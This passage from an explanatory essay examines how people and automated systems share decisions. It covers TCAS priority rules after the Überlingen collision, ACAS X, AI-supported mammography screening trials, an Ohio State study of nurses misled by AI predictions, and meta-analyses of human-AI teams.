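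The rules were unclear about whether the crew should follow the controller or TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but put this requirement in its technical specifications for equipment. Its operating procedures described TCAS as assistance and let pilots exercise their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS, yet prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. A leaflet from a group of European aviation authorities said that pilots should follow the advisory if the two conflicted, but it was not legally binding on either airline.

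The Tupolev's commander could have found support in his manual for either choice, but the manual also prohibited descending against the advisory. Neither crew had rehearsed an advisory that contradicted a controller in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with TCAS in one, but the Tupolev's crew had not.

The BFU lists the contradictory rules and the night-shift staffing as systemic causes. Clearer rules about which instruction took priority could have saved the aircraft after the controller's lapse, and a second controller at the screens might have prevented the conflict from developing.

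### The near-collision over Japan and the new rules

Much the same thing had happened seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A Japanese controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines jets and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant the other aircraft. TCAS instructed the 747's crew to climb, but the captain continued down. The crew of the other jet, a DC-10, followed their TCAS advisory to descend. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time to swerve. The manoeuvre injured 100 people, but all 677 on board the two aircraft survived.

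In a report published in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision, the Japanese investigators called on ICAO to give advisories precedence. BFU made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Pilots can still physically override the equipment, as laws on human oversight often require, but the rule limits when they may do so.

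Engineers also changed what TCAS does when a crew disobeys. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could already reverse its advisories, so that the aircraft first instructed to descend would climb and the other would descend. However, it could do so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had added such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust the system less. The two jets descended at nearly the same rate, within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS never reversed the advisories.

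Engineers had developed a modification for this case before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. A later form of the change became part of version 7.1, which, according to FlightGlobal, European regulators made mandatory in 2015, thirteen years after the collision. The change reduced the original logic's heavy dependence on both crews obeying, since the system can now prevent a collision even if one crew does not.

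### Why the machine has priority, and what that costs

Time is one reason to give TCAS priority over the controller. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not appear on it until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. The pilots could not rely on their eyes because, at night and at that altitude, they had no reference for judging another aircraft's height, and the two aircraft were closing by about 365 metres every second.

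Coordination is a stronger reason, since TCAS issues the two crews' advisories as a pair. If one crew stays level despite its advisory, the other crew's manoeuvre still helps to separate the aircraft, but a crew that does the opposite of its advisory cancels that benefit. The controller could not take the advisories into account unless a pilot reported them, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. BFU recommended an automatic link to send advisories to controllers, as well as the priority rule.

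Giving the machine priority makes its errors more dangerous. Suppose two aircraft are about to pass safely at 36,000 and 35,000 feet, but the lower one's transponder wrongly reports 36,100. TCAS treats the lower aircraft as the higher one and issues a climb instruction to it and a descend instruction to the other. The two meet at the same height if each moves 500 feet, and pass 400 feet apart instead of 1,000 if each moves 700.

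Giving the controller priority would not solve this problem, because the altitude on the controller's screen comes from the same transponder and would contain the same error. A pilot who could see the other aircraft clearly in daylight might notice the error, but letting pilots trust their eyes over TCAS whenever the two disagreed would bring back the danger of incompatible manoeuvres. The ICAO rule makes behaviour predictable but leaves some risk from bad data. That tradeoff is reasonable as long as large altitude errors are much rarer than mistaken instructions or visual judgements.

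TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so giving it priority over the controller does not help in that case. The priority rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because crews have to manoeuvre for unnecessary advisories as well as real ones.

### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a successor, ACAS X, in 2008. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules for choosing advisories with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance.

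Engineers first describe an encounter as a set of possible states, covering such things as the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time left. They then specify how likely each state is to lead to every other state after a given advisory, and assign costs to bad outcomes. A collision costs a great deal, and an unnecessary advisory costs a little. For each state *s* and action *a*, the computer calculates

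*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and the last term is the cost of the best action available from *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states. The method, called dynamic programming, starts at the end of the encounter, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the chance of a collision is 0.3% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 30 points without the advisory and 20 with it, so the system issues the advisory. If the chances are 0.05% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 5 and 12, so the system issues no advisory. Engineers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for a given reduction in risk, but they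 now express that decision as a penalty instead of a fixed warning time.

In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for the current state in its table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus a message that no action is necessary. Sensors give only an estimate of the state, so the system accounts for that uncertainty when it consults the table. The table's values come from a probability model specified by engineers and do not change during flight, so ACAS X does not learn from its encounters.

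*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which used reinforcement learning to search for likely failures in ACAS X prototypes, reports that the new system is safer than TCAS and that it alerts and reverses its advisories less often. The European validation also included simulated pilots. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), its simulations used a standard pilot, who responds as the system expects, and a typical pilot, based on the wider range of responses from real crews. They also included errors in measured altitude. These tests come much closer to measuring how the system and pilot perform together than a check of the advisories alone, although a simulated pilot can only make the mistakes that its designers included.

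ICAO now accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1, but the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, considers only the ACAS Xa variant equivalent to version 7.1 in European airspace. Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that large aircraft there have had to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa since 10 March 2025. The two systems can coordinate with each other, and the International Federation of Airworthiness says that ACAS Xa is already in service.

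In the United States, the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac in January 2025 prompted proposals for wider adoption of collision-avoidance systems. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, and TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, leaving the decision to the pilots and the controller. A year later, FlightGlobal reported that a bill that would require the FAA to plan for widespread use of ACAS X had still not been enacted. Another bill, introduced in the House in February 2026, would require more aircraft to carry collision-avoidance equipment. Congress.wiki (2026) records its last progress on 14 April.

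## Reading mammograms with AI and radiologists

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether the woman should come back for further tests. They have more time than the pilots over Überlingen, but the work is monotonous because they find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader added 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading doubles the reading time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

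Countries organise double reading differently. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and either can send a case to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. In the German study described below, conferences discussed 11.8% of examinations and recalled 4.2% of the women. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes it more likely that both miss the same cancer.

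AI can enter this process in several ways, which differ mainly in who can still catch a cancer that the AI misses.

| Role of the AI | Human readings before any consensus meeting | Who can catch a cancer the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one reader | One | The remaining radiologist |
| Sorts examinations by risk | One or two, depending on the score | One radiologist if the score is low |
| Clears low-risk examinations alone | None for those it clears | Nobody, until symptoms appear or the next screening |
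| Acts as a safety net after human reading | Two | Both radiologists |

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested sorting by risk. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial population. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. Once each woman's images were ready, software assigned her at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

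The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, and two radiologists read those as usual.

The radiologists also knew the AI's risk score when they began reading. For scores of 8 or more, the software could mark suspicious areas on the image, but readers were supposed to look for themselves before switching the marks on. Under the trial's instructions, they were also supposed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The AI influenced how much human attention each case received, but only radiologists could clear or recall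 anyone.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations if they knew cancer was rare among them, and would overlook less on high-scoring ones if they knew it was common there. But a cancer with a wrongly low score may be easier to miss, because only one radiologist reads the examination and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

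### The arithmetic of workload

If nine in ten examinations get one reading and the rest get two, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman

which is 45% fewer than the usual 2.0. The trial came close to this figure by a slightly different route. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, and adding the 0.7% without a score gives about 1.08 readings per woman. The trial's count also includes consensus meetings, at which two radiologists look again at a difficult case. They held one for just under 4% of women in both groups, which adds about 0.08 readings per woman. The totals were therefore about 1.15 and 2.07, a reduction of 44%.

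Before the trial, the researchers worried that radiologists reading alone would send more cases to consensus, cancelling part of the saving, but the consensus rate hardly changed. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it for the first 80,000 women. At 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the AI group's examinations than the control group's.

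### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026). These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
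| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

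The result for interval cancers is weaker than many headlines suggested. Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The 20% margin is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in return for fewer readings. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was too small to show that AI-supported reading is better on this measure.

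The lower miss rate may overstate the benefit of AI. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Including those found at screening, the totals are 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, or that would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one screening earlier may well help the woman, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment.

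The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The next screening round will provide better evidence, because if radiologists found a group's cancers early, that group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

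### Why interval cancers are the better test

An interval cancer counts against the programme however it was missed. The cancer may have been invisible on the image, the AI may have given it a low score, the only reader may have overlooked it, or a consensus meeting may have dismissed it. Testing the AI on stored images covers only the low scores. It also relies largely on cancers that radiologists found at the time, which favours an AI that agrees with them.

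*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but no better at recognising the interval cancers they had missed. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version, and to 44.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before.

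Stored images can also differ from those seen in daily work. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers on stored images from the UK's National Health Service, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data distribution had shifted and they had to recalibrate the thresholds.

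Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of them. If the same proportion held in MASAI's control group, perhaps 29 of its 93 interval cancers were visible in hindsight. A true reduction of 11 interval cancers would then be a large part of what any change in reading could achieve, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

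### What MASAI cannot separate

MASAI changed both the number of radiologists who read each examination and the information they had while reading, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Removing a reader does not directly find cancers, so the scores and marks are the obvious explanation for the 76 additional cancers. Sorting the examinations may also have helped, perhaps by leaving radiologists less tired or by gathering most of the cancers into one short list that they read with special care.

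A trial with four groups could separate the effects by testing each way of assigning readers both with and without the AI's information. Without such a trial, a hospital that used the AI's sorting but hid its scores from radiologists, to prevent automation bias, could not assume that it would get MASAI's results. A hospital that now uses independent double reading could not assume this either, because the second readers in MASAI's control group could see the first reader's opinion.

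The radiologists' behaviour may also have changed during the trial. The AI group had 20% more detected cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women analysed, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to read with the AI and came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial involved one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A less experienced radiologist reading alone may do worse when the AI's score is wrong.

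### PRAIM in German screening

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, every examination still had two human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious examinations to be clear, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The alert came after the radiologist's own judgement, so it could not influence the first reading.

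The safety net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women involved turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many cancers were among the 1,156 examinations in which radiologists rejected the alert.

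After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were slightly lower with AI. The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some chose after seeing the tag. These radiologists used the AI software for the normal cases, where it had least to offer, and switched to their old program for the harder ones, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together.

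This habit left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the correction roughly doubled the difference. The correction gave most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of being read with or without AI, given the tag and the pair of radiologists. When the researchers simulated a comparison in which the AI had no effect, the method correctly found almost no effect. This is a serious check, but it cannot replace random assignment. One of the study's authors is the chief technology officer of Vara, the company that makes the software.

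PRAIM nevertheless helps with the question that MASAI leaves open. Detection rose even though every examination kept all its readers, which suggests that information from an AI can help radiologists find additional cancers without any sorting of examinations. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different software in different programmes, and PRAIM's 2025 results did not include interval cancers.

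A safety net can also send the woman for a different test, which helps when the mammogram shows nothing even in hindsight. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out women at high risk whose mammograms radiologists had judged clear. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less frequent among those who then had an MRI.

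### Replacing a reader or clearing cases alone

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, examined replacing one of two radiologists with AI. Both radiologists and the AI read the same examinations, and the researchers compared what different combinations would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer, which was close enough to count as non-inferior. But no woman in the study depended on the AI alone. The radiologists also did not see its results, so the study could not show how a radiologist behaves when the AI is the only other reader.

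Results from MASAI's first 80,000 women provide some evidence about going further and letting the AI clear cases without any radiologist. The figures below are for the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, the programme would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers it detected, or 2.5%, and avoided about two thirds of the remaining readings. Norwegian researchers reached a similar estimate using stored three-dimensional mammograms. Their scheme would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

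PRAIM's researchers ran the same kind of calculation. If the AI had cleared every examination it tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower, but the AI would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers. This would have cut readings by 57% but reading time by only about 46%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

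All these estimates count only the cancers that somebody found. A radiologist who knows that the AI has tagged an examination as normal may look less carefully, and a cancer that both miss is not counted. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged as normal when they used the AI software and 0.23 when they did not. This is only weak evidence that they looked less carefully, since it rests on 45 cancers and the radiologists chose which software to use. They also recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations were tagged as normal when using the AI software, which does not look like inattention.

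The AI also assesses only the image. In the MASAI analysis, about a quarter of the recalls among women with AI scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let the AI clear women with these scores would still need someone to act on reported symptoms.

Researchers disagree about how far AI should replace radiologists in reading mammograms. Fredrik Strand, the senior author of the ScreenTrustCAD study, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Gommers said in 2026 that MASAI does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Alexander Katalinic, who led PRAIM, suggested in Inside Precision Medicine that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for cases tagged as normal.

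The evidence best fits the middle position. MASAI tested having one person read low-scoring mammograms and followed the women for two years, whereas the case for no human reading comes from recalculating old results. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader.

### Do radiologists lose their skill?

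A radiologist who always reads with AI may become worse at reading without it, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. But in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) also found a possible loss of skill. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there started using AI for other colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

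MASAI shows no such decline, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. The control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 in the first analysis and 5.0 in the full trial, so radiologists who also used the AI did not become noticeably worse without it over 20 months. However, random assignment had each of them reading unaided for about half of their sessions, which kept them in practice. A programme that used AI for every examination would remove both that practice and the unaided results that could reveal a decline. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could make radiologists rely on the AI too much over time.

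## Nurses assessing patients with AI predictions

The MASAI trial counted cancers across tens of thousands of examinations, so its totals do not show what radiologists did when the AI was badly wrong about one woman. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, studied that situation with nurses and nursing students. (Woods had co-written the 2002 criticism of Fitts-style lists.) An AI predicted whether a patient would have an emergency, and the participant decided how worried to be. The AI could not call for help, so its predictions mattered only if they changed the participant's judgement.

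### The experiment

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The display always showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

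- nothing;
- a prediction, in the form of a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with a solid red bar;
- annotations pointing out data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted high concern as good performance for emergency patients and low concern as good performance for everyone else.

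*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that participants performed 53–67% better with AI predictions than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so they could also mislead participants.

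Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm had suggested that the two would work well together, because the algorithm struggled with cases that unaided participants found easy. But participants who saw a misleading prediction misjudged those same cases. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues believe the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

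### What the percentages measure

A fall of more than 100% must refer either to a score that can become negative or to an error that more than doubled. It cannot refer to the share of patients whom participants judged correctly, because a share cannot drop below zero. Neither the university nor the authors' article gives the formula, and the two possibilities have different implications.

| If the score is | Rating without AI | Rating if 60% better | Rating if 110% worse |
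|---|---|---|---|
| Points above the midpoint of 5 | 8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Distance from the ideal rating of 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 5.8 |

With the first score, the average participant's concern about a patient in an emergency falls just below the midpoint, to slightly unconcerned. With the second, concern falls but stays above the midpoint. Morey and colleagues write that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, which fits the first score better. In either case, the percentages describe ratings that nobody in the experiment had to act on. They do not mean that twice as many patients would come to harm.

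The figures also come from the two extremes of the AI's performance and do not show how often each occurs. The middle of each range is a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If both applied to the same unaided score, an AI that was badly wrong about a third of patients and right about the rest would still raise the average slightly, because two thirds of 60 is 40 and a third of 108 is 36. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt an AI that misled its nurses about one patient in three. The real break-even error rate is probably lower, because participants did well without AI on the cases where the algorithm was weak and so had more to lose there.

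### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020. The testers choose cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They have people work on these cases with and without the AI, and compare the results separately for each level of AI performance. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that measuring joint performance as the challenge increases should help engineers anticipate situations they have not tested. An untested error will probably do limited damage if people's ratings get only slightly worse as the predictions get worse, but it could be disastrous if the ratings get much worse. Extrapolation from only ten cases is rough, though.

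Because the testers deliberately include many failures, their results do not show how often nurses on a real ward would go wrong. For that, a hospital also needs to know from its own records how common each level of AI performance is:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of emergencies at level *k*) × (miss rate of nurse and AI together at level *k*)

The sum runs over all levels of AI performance. Testing the algorithm alone can provide the first factor, but the second requires a joint test.

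Joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and take expertise to design. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. Asking users whether the AI helps them is cheaper but unreliable. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

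Morey and colleagues also warn against fixing each failure that a test reveals and then declaring the system safe. The test will have missed other failures, and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather test whether nurses can notice and recover from an AI error that nobody anticipated.

### How a more accurate AI can do more harm

A made-up example shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing an AI. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an emergency. A nurse working alone misses 6 of the emergencies and raises 90 false alarms. The hospital can buy one of two AIs, and the nurse will act on every emergency the AI flags.

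AI A is right about 90% of the patients. It misses 20 emergencies but gives those patients middling scores, so the nurse studies their charts as carefully as before and recognises 17 of them. AI B is right about 97% of the patients. It misses only 12 emergencies, but estimates that each of these patients has a 2% chance of needing emergency care. The nurse would have recognised all 12 without help, but recognises only 2 after seeing the low scores.

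| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 6 | 90 | 90.4% |
| Nurse with AI A | 3 | 70 | 92.7% |
| Nurse with AI B | 10 | 20 | 97.0% |

In separate tests, AI B finds all 6 emergencies that the nurse misses, and the nurse finds all 12 that AI B misses, so the joint-miss formula gives a rate of zero. Together they miss 10, because once AI B's score is on the screen, the nurse finds only 17% of the emergencies that AI B misses, down from 100%. In the formula for the overall miss rate, the 88% of emergencies that AI B finds have a miss rate of zero and the 12% that it misses have a miss rate of 83%, which comes to 10%.

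A joint test would also fail to reveal the problem if the hospital looked only at the last column. Compared with the nurse alone, AI B prevents 70 false alarms but adds 4 missed emergencies. That is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does less harm than 17.5 false alarms, which seems unlikely in intensive care. AI A reduces both kinds of error. Making AI B more accurate might not help. For example, halving its false alarms would raise its accuracy to about 98% without preventing any of the 10 missed emergencies.

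### People, AI and combinations in 106 experiments

The Ohio State results come from one task and one algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis calls it augmentation when the combination beats people alone, and synergy when it beats whichever of the two is better alone. MASAI is evidence of augmentation only, because no women in the trial had their mammograms read by AI alone.

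To compare results measured in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is approximately

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For augmentation, *g* was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. For synergy, *g* was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so the combination did somewhat worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

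The synergy results varied widely between groups of experiments.

| Results included | Number of results | *g* for synergy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 |
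| Published in 2023 | 65 | +0.11 |

In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Detecting a hazard and deciding whether to stop an action are decision tasks, so the less favourable result for decision tasks is the relevant one.

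In two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone only where they were already better than it on their own. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

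The net change combines two opposite effects, because people can correct an AI's errors and spoil its correct answers. In every 100 hotel reviews, people spoiled 4 more answers than they corrected. They may have spoiled 4 and corrected none, or spoiled 14 and corrected 10. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the meta-analysis and sensibly argues that designers should measure a human check's corrective effect in the actual oversight arrangement. This requires recording corrected and spoiled answers separately.

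Despite the average loss, a hospital may have reason to keep its nurses involved when an AI scores higher alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that many of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy, while in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can be extremely harmful. Keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent those errors, even if average accuracy falls. The Ohio State experiment gives reason to doubt that they will, since participants failed to correct severe errors on cases they could have judged well alone.

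The loss also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. Results with deep learning models averaged −0.02, compared with −0.59 for simpler models, so much of the overall loss comes from older research and technology.

### Newer results with generative AI

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The newer studies do not show the improvement in synergy that seemed to be under way in 2022 and 2023, but the two collections are too different to form a trend.

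Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone and could be used to estimate synergy. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The synergy result is therefore much less secure than the augmentation result. The augmentation result may also be inflated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

AI agents found the papers, judged their relevance and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company also checked samples. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in its sample of extracted results. The researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors, so correlated misses are a possible problem here too.

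Experiments that divided a task into parts, with people doing some and the AI others, had better results on both measures. The 2024 analysis had contained only three such experiments, too few to support a conclusion. The new evidence is still only a correlation, because these experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, as in the Ohio State experiment.

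### What explanations and training can repair

Designers often add explanations hoping that people will notice when an AI's reasoning is poor. In the Ohio State experiment, participants followed wrong predictions even when the annotated data on the screen did not support them. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction bar "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had.

The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from explanations. Synergy was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. Showing the AI's confidence seemed to help a little, with synergy of −0.12 when it was shown and −0.29 when it wasn't, but that difference was not significant either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence displays and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

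In their 2026 analysis, by contrast, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. But over-reliance can increase along with augmentation. Suppose people are right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI in 90. If explanations persuaded people to accept every AI answer, their score would rise from 80 to 90, but they would catch none of the AI's ten errors. To find out whether explanations reduce over-reliance, researchers have to look at the cases where the AI is wrong.

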